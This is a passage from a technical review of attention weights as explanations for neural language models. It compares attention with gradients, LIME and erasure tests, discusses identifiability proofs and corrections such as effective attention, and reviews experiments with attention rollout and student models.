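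One reply is that attention takes less compute, because the model calculates it anyway. Bastings and Filippova answered that a gradient takes only one line of code and one backward pass. Recent timings mostly support them. In *Faithfulness Evaluation for Decoder-only LLM Attributions with Controlled Retained Information*, Huang and Chan (2026) needed 0.31 seconds per film review to extract attention from Llama-3.1-8B and 0.63 seconds to compute the plain gradient. The difference matters more to someone who scores text continuously. Cohen-Wang and colleagues learned how much weight to give each attention head. They could then score a text in less than an eighth of the time a backward pass takes, and their scores predicted the effects of removing text better than a gradient baseline did.

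A stronger reply is that a method built to measure input importance may measure it badly. *When LRP Diverges from Leave-One-Out in Transformers* (2025) describes cases in which different ways of grouping a network's operations give different LRP scores, even though the network computes the same function. Integrated gradients avoids this problem, but its scores depend on the choice of baseline. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* objects to gradients more generally, because sensitivity to tiny changes need not predict the effect of removing a whole word.

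Attention can also do well when the right answer is known. *Saliency Maps are Ambiguous* (2025) tests explanation methods on artificial tasks built from AND, OR and XOR (true when exactly one of two inputs is true). A very basic way of combining attention weights was among the three best methods overall and came first on three tasks that mixed XOR with the other relations. These tasks are far simpler than language, but the results are evidence against a general rule that saliency methods beat attention.

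Bastings and Filippova's argument still holds for its stated goal. A developer who wants to know how much each word mattered has no reason to prefer raw attention weights unless they have done better in a test on a similar model. The argument doesn't extend to other goals, as Bastings and Filippova acknowledge in a section headed "Attention is not not interesting". Someone studying how a network moves information between positions needs to know what its heads attend to, and a list of word scores cannot show that.

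### The direction of an effect

An item can matter because it counts against the model's answer, but attention weights are never negative, so a heatmap cannot show this. Liu, Li and colleagues (2022), in *Rethinking Attention-Model Explainability through Faithfulness Violation Test*, measured how often this misleads. They took the item x* with the largest explanation score in absolute value, removed it, and recorded the fall in the model's confidence in its original answer ŷ:

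$$\Delta C=f(x)_{\hat y}-f(x\setminus x^*)_{\hat y}$$

The explanation fails if its score for x* and ΔC have opposite signs. Attention therefore fails whenever removing the most attended item makes the model more confident. Liu and colleagues averaged the results over three ways of removing an item: deleting it, blocking attention to it, and replacing it with a blank.

The table shows how often four scores failed on restaurant and business reviews (Yelp), news topics (AG News) and questions about pictures (VQA 2.0). The gradient is taken with respect to the attention weight.

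| Score | Yelp | AG News | VQA 2.0 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention | 31% | 28% | 40% |
| Attention × sign of gradient | 16% | 18% | 27% |
| Attention × size of gradient | 15% | 7% | 25% |
| Attention × gradient | 2% | 3% | 6% |

Liu and colleagues mainly blame the missing signs, and the second row supports this explanation. Multiplying by the sign alone leaves the same item on top, so the improvement comes entirely from getting the direction of its effect right. But the scores in the third row also improve on attention without having signs, so that improvement must come from selecting different items. This suggests that attention often highlights an item that has little effect on the answer when a better candidate is available.

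Integrated gradients also failed, at rates ranging from 4% on one model to 23% on another. Failures generally became more common as Liu and colleagues added layers. Other measures of faithfulness did not detect the problem. In two models that answer questions about pictures, attention was wrong about the direction of the top item's effect about 40% of the time, yet it still scored well on standard erasure tests. Those tests average over many items, which can hide an error about the top one.

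An item can support the answer and still fail this test. In the first invented text above, the third item favours the label, with an s of 1, but erasing it and rescaling the weights raises ℓ from 1.9 to 2.0 because the remaining items favour the label more strongly. Some of the failures could be of this kind. Even so, attention weights alone do not justify assuming that a highlighted word supports the answer.

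### What erasure can miss

Erasure is an imperfect measure of importance, because redundant evidence in a text can hide a real cause, as can compensation by a Transformer's later heads. Serrano and Smith's figure of 84% to 90% therefore shows that the top sentence was rarely necessary for the label, but not that it played no part. Redundancy is a weaker defence of attention in the multiple-item test, because both rankings were tested on the same redundant texts and erasing items in gradient order usually changed the label with fewer erasures.

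Erasure can also produce inputs unlike anything in the model's training data. Many researchers have worried that a drop in confidence might then reflect the strangeness of the input instead of the loss of information. Hase, Xie and Bansal (2021), in *The Out-of-Distribution Problem in Explainability and Search Methods for Feature Importance Explanations*, found this objection incomplete. They argued that the problem is what the resulting score means, not why confidence fell. For a given trained model, the cause of the drop is certain because only the input was changed.

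They illustrate it with a model trained to classify single words as positive or negative. A word's importance is the model's confidence for that word minus its confidence for a blank token put in its place. The blank never appeared in training, so the model could not have learned what to predict for it. Its prediction for the blank, and therefore the importance score, depends largely on its initial weights and training settings, although people expect the score to reflect what the model learned from data.

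This matters more for some ways of removing words than for others. Hase and colleagues removed the same random words from texts in five ways and measured how much accuracy the models kept. The models kept the most when the researchers blocked attention to the words or replaced them with a blank token. Setting the words' vectors to zero lowered accuracy by up to 10 percentage points more than the blank token did.

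Their remedy is to also train models on texts with most of the words removed. This made models up to 23 points more accurate on such texts and lowered accuracy on ordinary texts by only 0.7 points on average. Comprehensiveness, a common score for explanations, is the drop in a model's confidence after removing the words that an explanation ranks highest. For explanations found in the same way, this score fell by as much as 24 points after this training. Much of the original score had presumably come from the model's reaction to strange inputs.

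Established saliency methods did poorly in these tests. LIME, which fits a simple linear model to predictions on altered copies of a text, was the best of those compared. Another common score, sufficiency, is the drop in the model's confidence when only the highest-ranked words remain, so lower is better. Random search beat LIME on this score in 9 of 10 comparisons. The comparison favors random search, because it tries many random sets of words and keeps the one with the best score, while LIME does not optimize the score directly.

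A researcher can reduce the problem for input words by substituting others that are likely in the same context. *Optimal ablation for interpretability* (2024) points out that this does not work well for a model's internal components, because they are usually almost fully determined by one another. A classifier computes its attention weights from its hidden states, so it would not have produced an erased pattern from those states, even if the remaining weights are rescaled.

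### Comparisons on large language models

Evaluations of large language models handle these problems unevenly. *Layer-wise Target Propagation* (2026) still removes tokens by setting their vectors to zero, which did badly in Hase and colleagues' comparison. *Probabilistic Attribution For Large Language Models* (2026) notes that deleting tokens can shift the input away from normal text and that many implementations substitute a baseline token. *Hessian-Enhanced Token Attribution (HETA)* (2026) reports that its ranking of methods stayed the same in tests that retrain the model on altered texts, but omits the figures. Retraining makes the altered texts familiar to the model, but it also means testing a different model from the one that needs explaining.

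Cohen-Wang and colleagues blocked attention to the removed text in every layer and head. This is one of the better options, but it may favour their method, since attention weights are a natural guide to the effect of blocking attention. Their learned combination of heads worked about as well when they trained it on a general set of examples as when they trained it on the task at hand. *Real-Time Visual Attribution Streaming in Thinking Model* uses a similar approach for pictures, but it takes its attention features only from correct answers, so its success may not extend to wrong answers, which people most often want to debug.

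Huang and Chan examined a subtler problem. A recent test avoids removing all the top words at once by keeping each word with a probability equal to its importance score and setting the vectors of the others to zero. It then measures how close the model's output remains to the original. A method that gives high scores to everything keeps more words and so tends to do better, however poor its ranking. On film reviews, random scores easily beat attention:

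| Method | Words kept on average | Sufficiency score (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|
| Value zeroing | 8 | 0.032 |
| Attention | 17 | 0.052 |
| DeepLIFT | 20 | 0.087 |
| Grad-ELLM | 62 | 0.138 |
| Random | 80 | 0.132 |

Value zeroing erases token representations one at a time, and DeepLIFT is related to integrated gradients. Grad-ELLM, Huang and Chan's own method, combines gradients with attention.

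To make the comparison fair, Huang and Chan raise all of a method's scores to a power α, chosen so that their average equals a target π:

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{i=1}^{m}s_i^{\alpha}=\pi$$

Here m is the number of words and s_i is the importance score of word i. For example, scores of 0.81, 0.25 and 0.04 average 0.37. With α = 0.5 they become 0.9, 0.5 and 0.2, which average 0.53 and keep the same order. Every method then keeps the same expected number of words. Huang and Chan repeat the test for values of π from 0.05 to 0.95 and combine the results.

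After this correction, attention in the last layer ranked between fourth and seventh of nine methods on Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. Its worst result was on comprehensiveness for one of these models, where it averaged 0.768, slightly below the 0.779 for random scores. That average depends heavily on BoolQ, a dataset of yes-or-no questions, because scores on it were several times larger than those on some other datasets. Without BoolQ, attention would have come second. On Llama-3.1-70B, attention ranked first of eight methods on sufficiency and second on comprehensiveness, just behind Grad-ELLM.

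Attention also did well in a more traditional test on Mistral-7B. Deleting the words it ranked highest changed the model's answer more often than deleting those chosen by any other method. These results are better than the debate of 2019 and 2020 would suggest, but they do not support a general ranking, because the order of methods varied with the model, dataset and test, and the margins were often small. Huang and Chan's main test still sets word vectors to zero, and they acknowledge that the altered inputs may differ from natural text.

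In another version of their test, Huang and Chan held every attention pattern fixed at its original values while they altered the words, so the output could change only through the content that the words passed on. On both smaller models, three gradient-based methods beat attention on sufficiency. They infer that some of the words a model attends to have little effect on its output.

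## Why different attention weights can give the same output

Suppose a head attends to three positions whose values are the single numbers 1, 2 and 3. The weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give an output of 0.2 + 1.2 + 0.6 = 2, and the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) give 0.5 + 1.5 = 2. In both cases, the rest of the network receives the same number and computes the same answer. But a heatmap would highlight the middle position for the first set of weights and leave it blank for the second.

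Arithmetic is enough to find the second set of weights. Raising both outer weights by λ and lowering the middle one by 2λ keeps their sum at 1 and leaves the output unchanged, because λ(1 − 4 + 3) = 0.

### Counting the alternatives

With n positions and value vectors v_s of length d, a set of changes δ_s to the weights leaves the head's output as it was if

$$\sum_s \delta_s v_s = 0,\qquad \sum_s \delta_s = 0$$

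The first condition gives d equations, one for each entry of the value vectors, and the second gives one more. There are n unknowns, so at least n − d − 1 linearly independent changes satisfy all the equations. In the example, this minimum is 3 − 1 − 1 = 1, and the change is (1, −2, 1). A head with value vectors of length 64 has at least 447 such changes when it attends to 512 positions, and at least 9,935 when it attends to 10,000.

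Brunner, Liu and colleagues (2019) proved this result for Transformers in *On Identifiability in Transformers*. They call a head's attention weights identifiable if the head's output determines them uniquely. The changed weights must also stay non-negative, which is possible because a softmax makes every weight strictly positive, so a small enough change in any direction cannot make one negative. The experiments used BERT, a 2018 language model whose heads have value vectors of length 64, so its attention weights can be identifiable only on texts of up to 65 tokens.

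The proof shows that infinitely many alternatives exist, but they may all be close to the original. With values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) can move only as far as (0.97, 0.03, 0) in one direction and (0.985, 0, 0.015) in the other, so a heatmap of any alternative still highlights the first position. The weights (0.01, 0.98, 0.01) can move all the way to (0.5, 0, 0.5), because the values 1 and 3 average to 2. A dominant weight can shift to other positions only if their value vectors can together reproduce what it contributed, which the number of independent changes does not determine.

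Jain and Wallace searched for alternative weights in classifiers that constrain the weights even less. A binary classifier's final layer reduces the weighted sum to one logit, so the weights must satisfy only two equations, instead of d + 1, to keep the prediction fixed. For an average film review of 179 words, the weights can change in at least 177 independent ways that leave the logit exactly the same.

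### Whether a head could produce them

A head computes its weights from queries and keys, so it may be unable to produce the alternative weights that would give the same output. Bhardwaj, Majumder and colleagues (2021) objected in *More Identifiable yet Equally Performant Transformers for Text Classification* that the proof had left out this step. The scores for all queries form an n × n matrix whose rank, the number of linearly independent rows, cannot exceed the length of a key. The head can produce an alternative set of weights only if a score matrix within this rank limit yields them.

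To test this, Bhardwaj and colleagues trained a one-layer classifier on film reviews. For each review of 66 to 128 tokens, they constructed 1,000 random alternative sets of attention weights that left the head's output unchanged. Every alternative needed a score matrix with a rank above 64, the maximum the keys allow. This is good evidence that the head cannot produce a typical alternative, but random sampling would almost never find a low-rank matrix even if many suitable ones existed. Bhardwaj and colleagues accept that ordinary attention weights can still be non-unique.

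If only one query changes and the keys stay fixed, the query has 64 adjustable numbers, and keeping the output fixed imposes 64 conditions. There is then normally no continuous range of alternative weights around the original ones, although separate solutions may exist further away. If the keys can change too, any single row of positive weights can come from some choice of query and keys. The rank limit restricts the attention pattern as a whole, but someone explaining a classifier usually looks at one row.

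Bhardwaj and colleagues also redesigned the layer to make its weights unique for longer texts. They lengthened the value vectors to 512 and added the heads' outputs together instead of placing them side by side. The weights were then identifiable up to about 380 tokens. The limit was below 512 probably because longer texts contain more tokens whose vectors are combinations of others. With keys of length 64, accuracy rose from 0.803 to 0.877 on film reviews and also rose on the other nine datasets, although the new layer had more parameters. The ordinary layer reached 0.884 on film reviews with keys of length 1, so the task probably depended little on attention. Bhardwaj and colleagues measured rank and accuracy but did not test whether the unique weights better predict the effects of interventions.

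A model's outputs on many inputs can also determine attention weights that a single output does not. *Provably Learning Multi-Head Attention with Queries* (2026) proves that, in a single layer of heads, heads with different query-key matrices cannot cancel each other out on every input. Once heads that share a matrix are merged, the layer's outputs on all inputs determine the matrices, and therefore the weights on each text. A different way of computing attention might produce the same output as the layer on one text, but it would produce a different output on another.

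### Large weights on small vectors

Even unique weights can mislead, because a large weight on a tiny value vector contributes almost nothing. Kobayashi, Kuribayashi and colleagues (2020), in *Attention is Not Only a Weight*, proposed measuring the length of what each position actually adds:

$$y_i=\sum_j \alpha_{ij}f(x_j),\qquad \text{contribution of } j=\|\alpha_{ij}f(x_j)\|$$

Here f(x_j) is the value vector of position j after the head's output matrix has transformed it, and the double bars stand for a vector's length. They applied the measure to BERT on 992 Wikipedia passages. Within a head, the lengths of the transformed vectors typically varied by about 22% around their average, so for many words the weights alone approximated the measure fairly well.

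The separator token, which BERT's input format places after each passage, received very large attention weights, but its transformed vectors were short. The rank correlation between weight and vector length was −0.69 for the separator, compared with −0.25 for commas and periods and −0.06 for ordinary tokens. When vector length was included, the separator's contribution was generally small. Frequent words also had shorter transformed vectors than rare ones, but their attention weights showed no such relation to frequency.

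The separator is an attention sink like those Fesser and colleagues later found in vision transformers, where some sinks switch a head off. Clark and colleagues had earlier used gradients to show that BERT's predictions hardly respond to changes in attention to the separator, and the short vectors explain why. This agreement supports the measure, but the gradients only cover small changes. The length of a contribution predicts the effect of removing it, but not the effect of redirecting the attention elsewhere, which was the disruptive intervention in the vision transformers.

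Kobayashi and colleagues also recovered word correspondences from a German-to-English translation system. Vector lengths matched human annotations more accurately than weights did. This shows that the lengths are informative about the data, but it is weaker evidence about causes, since a length has no direction. For example, if two positions each have a weight of 0.5 and their vectors are (5, 0) and (−5, 0), each contributes a length of 2.5, but the head's output is zero because the vectors point in opposite directions.

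### Attention without its redundant part

Brunner and colleagues proposed a correction called effective attention, which removes from the weights whatever the value vectors cancel out. Let T be the matrix whose rows are the transformed value vectors, and A the attention pattern. The combinations of positions that T maps to zero form its left null space, and effective attention is

$$A^{\perp}=A-\text{Projection}_{\text{null space}}(A)$$

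Replacing the attention weights with effective attention leaves the output AT unchanged by construction. For values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) and (0.5, 0, 0.5) both have the effective attention (0.14, 0.29, 0.43). These effective weights sum to 0.86 because they need not sum to 1, and effective weights can also be negative.

In BERT, effective attention was identical to ordinary attention on texts shorter than 64 tokens and diverged as texts grew longer. Effective attention lacked ordinary attention's peak on the separator in the middle layers and its peak on punctuation in the last few layers. This fits Kobayashi and colleagues' result, because attention to a position whose vector is exactly zero lies entirely in the null space.

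Naim and Asher (2024), in *On explaining with attention matrices*, make stronger claims for a variant they call efficient attention. They add a column of ones to T before projecting, which keeps the sum of the weights at 1. They claim that the resulting weights always form a probability distribution and give minimal necessary and sufficient conditions for the model's output in context-dependent tasks. If that were right, it would largely restore attention as a causal explanation.

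The claim that efficient attention weights are probabilities is false. With values 1, 2 and 3, the weights (0.98, 0.01, 0.01) give an output of 1.03. The corresponding efficient attention is about (0.818, 0.333, −0.152), which sums to 1 and gives the same output but has a negative weight. The proof uses induction on the number of weights, and its second step treats the first n of n + 1 weights as if they summed to 1 on their own.

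Sufficiency holds trivially because the projection preserves the head's output and therefore everything computed from it. Naim and Asher's first experiment confirms this. They used single-layer classifiers like those in the 2019 debate, not Transformers, and replacing the weights with their efficient versions barely changed the predictions on four datasets. The original weights are sufficient in the same sense.

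Different efficient attention weights can lead to the same prediction, so a particular set of weights may not be necessary for it. Suppose two positions have value vectors (1, 0) and (1, 1), and the final layer uses only the first entry of the head's output. The weights (0.9, 0.1) and (0.1, 0.9) are both identifiable, so the projection does not change them. They give different outputs, (1, 0.1) and (1, 0.9), but the first entry is 1 in both, so the prediction is the same. The head's output determines the efficient attention, but a classifier's prediction usually discards most of that output.

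To show that changing efficient attention changes the prediction, Naim and Asher replaced each weight α with 1 − α and projected the result. The predictions changed by an average distance of 0.06 to 0.18, depending on the dataset. However, the new weights are not a probability distribution. For a 179-word review, they sum to 178 instead of 1, so the final layer receives a vector far outside its normal range. Testing a single extreme replacement also does not show that every change in efficient attention would alter the prediction.

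A more basic objection to both corrections is that the part of the weights they remove is redundant only while the value vectors stay the same. If the middle value in the first example rises from 2 to 3, the weights (0.2, 0.6, 0.2) give 2.6 and the weights (0.5, 0, 0.5) still give 2. The efficient attention for both is (⅓, ⅓, ⅓), which incorrectly predicts 2.33 in each case. Raw attention weights correctly predict how the head's output responds to a change in its values, even when they are not identifiable from the output. Neither projection can do so in general, because each depends only on the output and the value vectors, which can be the same for different weights.

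Effective attention and efficient attention can also disagree about the same sink. Suppose a separator with a value of 0 has a weight of 0.95, and a word with a value of 1 has the remaining 0.05. Effective attention is (0, 0.05), which removes the separator from the heatmap, while efficient attention is (0.95, 0.05). Effective attention matches the result of erasing the separator's contribution, which leaves the output unchanged. Efficient attention accounts for the constraint that the weights sum to 1, so any weight taken from the separator must go elsewhere. Moving all of it to the word would raise the output from 0.05 to 1.

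Removing the redundant part of the attention weights may discard evidence about the algorithm. The queries and keys produced the peak on the separator, and that peak can indicate that the head had no relevant token to attend to, even if the value vectors cancel its effect on the output.

### Words mixed in earlier layers

All of these corrections describe a head's immediate inputs, which after the first layer are mixtures of words. Brunner and colleagues measured the mixing in BERT by calculating how sensitive each hidden vector is to each input word, then dividing by the total over all words. The word at a position accounted for a median of 30.6% of the vector there after the first layer, 14.4% after the sixth, and 10.7% after the last. In the last two layers, some other word was the largest contributor to about 30% of the vectors.

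A linear map trained on the last layer's vectors could still identify the right word in the sentence 93% of the time. A vector can therefore reliably identify its word even when most of its sensitivity is to other words. That sensitivity matters more than identifiability to someone who reads a heatmap as showing which words a head draws on.

In *Telling BERT's Full Story*, Pascual, Brunner and Wattenhofer (2020) used the same sensitivity measure to compare each head's attention with its sensitivity to its immediate inputs and to the original words. They used texts of at most 64 tokens to avoid the identifiability problem. Attention agreed well with sensitivity to the immediate inputs, with an average correlation above 0.85 in 90% of heads, but much less well with sensitivity to the original words. For example, heads in early layers attended mostly to earlier positions and heads in later layers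 mostly to later ones, but the influence of the original words was spread far more evenly in the later layers. By then, the vectors at later positions already contained information from earlier words.

Pascual and colleagues treated attention as the correct answer and used the comparison to validate the gradient measure, so the high local correlation is not independent support for attention. The mismatch with the original words is more informative.

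*Quantifying Attention Flow in Transformers* (Abnar and Zuidema, 2020) presents two methods that try to trace attention back through the layers. Both first average the heads in each layer and then mix the resulting pattern W equally with the identity matrix, A = 0.5W + 0.5I, to represent what each position keeps through the residual stream. Attention rollout multiplies these matrices from layer to layer. Attention flow treats each weight as the capacity of a pipe and calculates the maximum flow from a late position to an input word.

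Suppose a two-layer model reads "dull film". In the first layer, "film" puts 0.8 of its attention on "dull" and 0.2 on itself, while "dull" attends only to itself. In the second layer, "film" puts 0.1 on "dull" and 0.9 on itself. After averaging with the identity matrix, the weights from "film" are 0.4 on "dull" and 0.6 on itself in the first layer, and 0.05 and 0.95 in the second. Rollout multiplies the weights along each of the two paths to "dull" and adds the products, which gives 0.05 × 1 + 0.95 × 0.4 = 0.43. Flow instead adds the smaller weight on each path, which gives 0.05 + 0.4 = 0.45. Both methods assign "dull" much more importance than its second-layer weight of 0.1 does.

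Abnar and Zuidema tested the methods on a six-layer model that predicts whether a missing verb should be singular or plural. They replaced each word in turn with a token for unknown words and recorded how much the probability of the correct answer changed. The table gives each method's average rank correlation with these changes over 2,000 sentences.

| Layer | Raw attention | Rollout | Flow |
|---|---|---|---|
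| 1 | 0.69 | 0.32 | 0.32 |
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.38 | 0.44 |
| 3 | −0.11 | 0.51 | 0.70 |
| 4 | −0.09 | 0.62 | 0.70 |
| 5 | 0.20 | 0.70 | 0.71 |
| 6 | 0.29 | 0.71 | 0.70 |

Both methods do much better than raw attention in the upper layers. But raw attention in the first layer, where each vector still represents a single word, does about as well as either method at its best, so tracing the weights through all six layers of this small model gained little over using the first layer alone. The correlations also varied a lot between sentences, with standard deviations of 0.22 or more.

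The improvement was slight on DistilBERT, a compressed version of BERT, trained to classify the sentiment of film reviews. For this model, Abnar and Zuidema compared the methods only with gradients, using 100 examples. In the last layer, the correlation with gradients was 0.09 for raw attention, 0.13 for rollout and 0.14 for flow. Language models that can attend only to earlier tokens need a further correction, because their first tokens receive more attention just by being available to every later position.

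Neither rollout nor flow uses value vectors or the layers between attention layers, and neither can show whether a word pushed the model toward or away from its answer. In one sentence where the verb model chose the correct answer, both methods gave high scores to the subject, "article", and to the plural "systems", which should have favoured the wrong answer. *Attention Meets Post-hoc Interpretability* (Lopardo, Precioso and Garreau, 2024) mentions a proof by Ethayarajh and Jurafsky that attention flows, unlike raw weights, are Shapley values, a standard way of dividing a total fairly among contributors. But these Shapley values divide the flow through the attention graph, so the proof does not show that they are faithful to the model's answer.

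*Transformer Interpretability Beyond Attention Visualization* (2020), a successor to rollout, uses layer-wise relevance propagation to score each head's attention for a given answer. It combines these scores with gradients, removes negative contributions and accumulates the result across layers. Its maps can therefore differ between possible answers, whereas rollout gives one map for all of them. Liu and colleagues' removal tests give some reason to expect that adding gradients helps.

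The same paper criticizes Abnar and Zuidema for not using benchmarks that define relevance independently of the model. Such benchmarks can test plausibility, which is whether a map highlights what people consider relevant. Replacing words and rerunning the model was the better choice for testing faithfulness.

### What gradients and LIME add to the weights

Lopardo and colleagues derived exactly how attention relates to other explanation methods in a simple model. It has one attention layer with several heads and a linear final layer, and takes its prediction from a single query. With one head, the gradient with respect to the vector e_t of word t is

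$$\nabla_{e_t}f=\alpha_t\left[W_v^{\top}w+\frac{w\cdot(v_t-\tilde v)}{\sqrt{d_k}}\,W_k^{\top}q\right]$$

Here w is the final layer, ṽ is the head's output, q is the query, and W_v and W_k are the value and key matrices. The first term in the brackets covers changes in the word's value, and the second covers changes in the attention it receives. α_t multiplies both terms, which helps explain why attention and gradients often correlate. They don't always match because the second term depends on how far the word's value is from the average the head computes.

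The result for LIME is closer to an intervention, since LIME alters a text by replacing random sets of words with a token for unknown words. For long texts in which no word repeats, the LIME score of word t is approximately

$$\beta_t\approx\tfrac{3}{2}\left(\alpha_t\,w\cdot v_t-\alpha'_t\,w\cdot v'_t\right)$$

where the primes mark the attention and value of the unknown-word token at the same position. The score is thus roughly proportional to what the word contributes minus what its replacement would contribute. If two words both have a weight of 0.01, the final layer reads their values as 2 and −2, and the replacement contributes nothing, then LIME scores them 0.03 and −0.03. A heatmap would give them the same shade.

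Lopardo and colleagues conclude that gradients and LIME can offer more useful insights than attention weights. For this model, the formulas justify that conclusion for questions about how replacing a word would affect the prediction. They also show that LIME's score depends on the replacement token, so a zero score may mean only that a word and its replacement contribute equally. The model has no residual stream, no non-linear layers apart from attention, and no earlier layers that mix information between words. In a deeper network, α_t would apply to a mixture of information from several words, so the formulas would no longer describe the effect of a single word.

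### Training hidden states to stay close to their words

Changing the training can reduce the mixing. *Staying True to Your Word*, which criticized the design of Wiegreffe and Pinter's adversary, attributes much of the problem with recurrent classifiers to hidden states that retain too little information about the words at their own positions. It proposes adding a word-level objective to training so that each hidden state has to keep that information. A weight on a hidden state is then closer to a weight on a word, and the paper reports that this makes attention a more credible explanation.

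Keeping hidden states close to their words addresses a different problem from Bhardwaj and colleagues' longer value vectors, which make the weights unique but still leave words mixed together in the hidden states. Hidden states that stay close to their words can still have value vectors that cancel out or have no effect on the final layer's output. Keeping them close also has a drawback, because recurrent networks and Transformers mix words to capture context. For example, the state at "bad" needs to reflect the "not" before it.

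## What trained attention weights transmit to another model or observer

One way to measure how informative attention weights are is to give them to an observer, either a second model or a person. If the observer predicts a target better with the weights than without them, the weights carry usable information about that target. The result depends on the target, the observer, and the control, which is usually the same observer given uninformative weights.

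### A classifier that reads one word at a time

Wiegreffe and Pinter built a classifier that turns each word into a vector without seeing the words around it, then predicts a label from a weighted average of the vectors. The classifier didn't learn the weights itself. They were supplied from outside and stayed fixed during training and testing. The texts and labels were the same in every condition, so any difference in performance had to come from the weights.

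They compared four sets of weights in the word-by-word classifier: uniform weights, weights from their trained recurrent classifier, weights from the adversary they had trained to imitate that classifier while distributing its attention differently, and weights the word-by-word classifier learned itself. The table shows the F1 scores. For comparison, the first column shows the score for labelling every text positive, calculated from the number of positive and negative texts in each test set.

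| Dataset | All positive | Uniform weights | Own weights | Recurrent model's weights | Adversary's weights |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Diabetes | 0.330 | 0.404 | 0.699 | 0.753 | 0.503 |
| Anemia | 0.777 | 0.873 | 0.920 | 0.931 | 0.932 |
| SST | 0.666 | 0.812 | 0.817 | 0.824 | 0.592 |
| IMDb | 0.665 | 0.863 | 0.888 | 0.905 | 0.700 |

The recurrent model's weights outperformed uniform weights on every dataset, with by far the largest gain on Diabetes. The discharge summaries in Diabetes average 1,858 tokens, and uniform weights probably give too little weight to the few that indicate the diagnosis. The word-by-word classifier with the recurrent model's weights also outperformed a full recurrent classifier with uniform weights there, which scored 0.706. On the short sentences of SST, the weights made little difference.

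The adversary's weights were worse than uniform weights on SST and IMDb, although the adversary's own predictions were about as accurate as the original model's. An accurate model can therefore have attention weights that are useless to another classifier. The Diabetes result is weaker evidence for this, because the adversary itself scored only 0.690 there, compared with 0.775 for the original model.

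Anemia is the only dataset where the adversary's weights worked as well as the original ones. Wiegreffe and Pinter point out that most texts in this dataset are positive and that positive texts tend to contain a few telltale words, which an adversary can hardly avoid. The adversary's attention also stayed closer to the original, with an average divergence of about 0.58, compared with more than 0.61 on the other datasets. The telltale words are probably the better explanation, because the difference in divergence is small and the difference in usefulness is large.

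This test scores predictions against the correct label, which is a fact about the data. Wiegreffe and Pinter conclude that the weights encode "some measure of token importance which is not model-dependent". If so, we can learn little from the weights about how a particular model works. A classifier that counts telltale words and one that stops at the first telltale word might both attend to "insulin", and their weights would help the word-by-word classifier equally.

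The main alternative explanation is that the weights contain the recurrent model's conclusions. That model had read the whole text before it computed the weights, and the word-by-word classifier received them at test time too. If the recurrent model attended to different kinds of words in positive and negative texts, its weights could reveal the label. A less troubling possibility is that the weights supply context the classifier lacks, for example if "bad" has a lower weight after "not". Weights from a second recurrent model, trained with a different random seed, would be a useful control. If they helped just as much, the information would probably be about the task rather than specific to one model.

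### Attention rank and the model's output

*Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* uses the model's own output as the target. It sorts the hidden states in each text by attention weight, then collects the top-ranked states from all texts in one group, the second-ranked states in another, and so on. For each rank r, it estimates

$$m_r=I\big(h_{(r)};\hat y\big)$$

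where h_(r) is the hidden state with the r-th largest weight and ŷ is the output. Because hidden states are continuous vectors, the study first sorts them into 50 to 200 clusters and uses the cluster labels. It then compares the ranking of the m_r with the ranking of the average attention weights, using a version of Kendall's τ that gives more importance to the highest ranks.

The average correlation was 0.80 for additive attention, which computes each score with a small neural network, and 0.45 for the scaled dot-product attention used in Transformers. A recurrent encoder with additive attention had the highest correlation, 0.92. Correlations were lower in models that spread their attention more evenly, so the study warns against drawing strong conclusions from small differences between weights.

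Part of this correlation follows from the arithmetic of a weighted average. If one hidden state has all the weight, the output depends only on that state, so no other state can have more mutual information with the output. A high correlation may therefore show only that heavily weighted states have a large influence on the average.

The adversarial models in the study fit this explanation. Their attention differed from the original, but the correlations fell by only 0.02 to 0.09. The study presents this as robustness, but it also means that the measure barely distinguishes ordinary attention from attention trained to be different. Wiegreffe and Pinter's test distinguished the two on most datasets, though with a stronger adversary. The two results are compatible because a recurrent hidden state can be informative even if the word at its position is not.

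The study also tested whether the attention layer learns to select informative states. Retraining the attention layer on fixed hidden states left the correlation unchanged or raised it. Fixing the attention and retraining the encoder lowered it, by as much as 1.70 on one question-answering task. However, the study describes the fixed attention values as constant. If this means they were all equal, their ranking was arbitrary and a fall would be expected.

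### Teaching a student to imitate the model

An observer who has the weights only while learning cannot simply read the answer from them later. Pruthi, Bansal and colleagues (2020), in *Evaluating Explanations*, used this idea to compare explanation methods. A teacher model labels a set of texts, and an explanation method highlights the 10% of tokens it ranks highest in each. A student model learns from the labels and the highlighting, and then has to predict the teacher's labels for new texts without any highlighting. The score is the share of new texts on which they agree:

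$$A(f_S,f_T)=\mathbb{E}_x\big[\mathbf 1\{f_S(x)=f_T(x)\}\big]$$

where f_S is the student, f_T is the teacher, and the bracketed term is 1 when they give the same label and 0 otherwise.

The teacher was a version of BERT that classified film reviews. Some students learned to move their own attention towards the words that the teacher's explanation highlighted. Others learned to predict the highlighted words as well as the label, a method that also works for a student without attention. The table shows percentage agreement for a BERT student trained by the first method and a recurrent student without attention trained by the second, with different numbers of training reviews.

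| Highlighting | BERT, 1,000 | BERT, 2,000 | Recurrent, 4,000 | Recurrent, 8,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 91.5 | 92.6 | 71.1 | 85.1 |
| Random words | 90.6 | 92.4 | 75.8 | 86.4 |
| LIME | 91.3 | 92.6 | 77.1 | 87.1 |
| Integrated gradients | 92.6 | 93.6 | 78.8 | 87.3 |
| Attention | 93.9 | 95.2 | 78.1 | 88.3 |

Attention helped the BERT student more than any other method did. The recurrent student with 4,000 reviews gained the most from attention, at 7.0 points. But random highlighting gave that student 4.7 points, so the choice of words accounts for only about 2.3 of those points. The second task seems to have helped regardless of which words were highlighted.

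Pruthi and colleagues also tested highlighting that encoded the label. They marked the first 10% of a review if the teacher model had classified it as positive and the next 10% if negative. The BERT student's agreement with the teacher, with 1,000 reviews, fell to 82.8%, so this highlighting did not help a student that would not have it at test time.

Although the target is the teacher's output, the highlighting may again convey more about the task than about the teacher. The teacher was right about 93.5% of reviews, so a student can imitate it well just by learning to recognize sentiment. Highlighting the words that express sentiment would help the student even if the teacher had relied on other words. In a separate experiment where the labels came from people, passages marked by human annotators also helped students. With 600 reviews, they raised agreement from 75.5% to 81.5%. Measuring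 agreement only on reviews that the teacher misclassified would better test whether the highlighting reveals something specific to the teacher.

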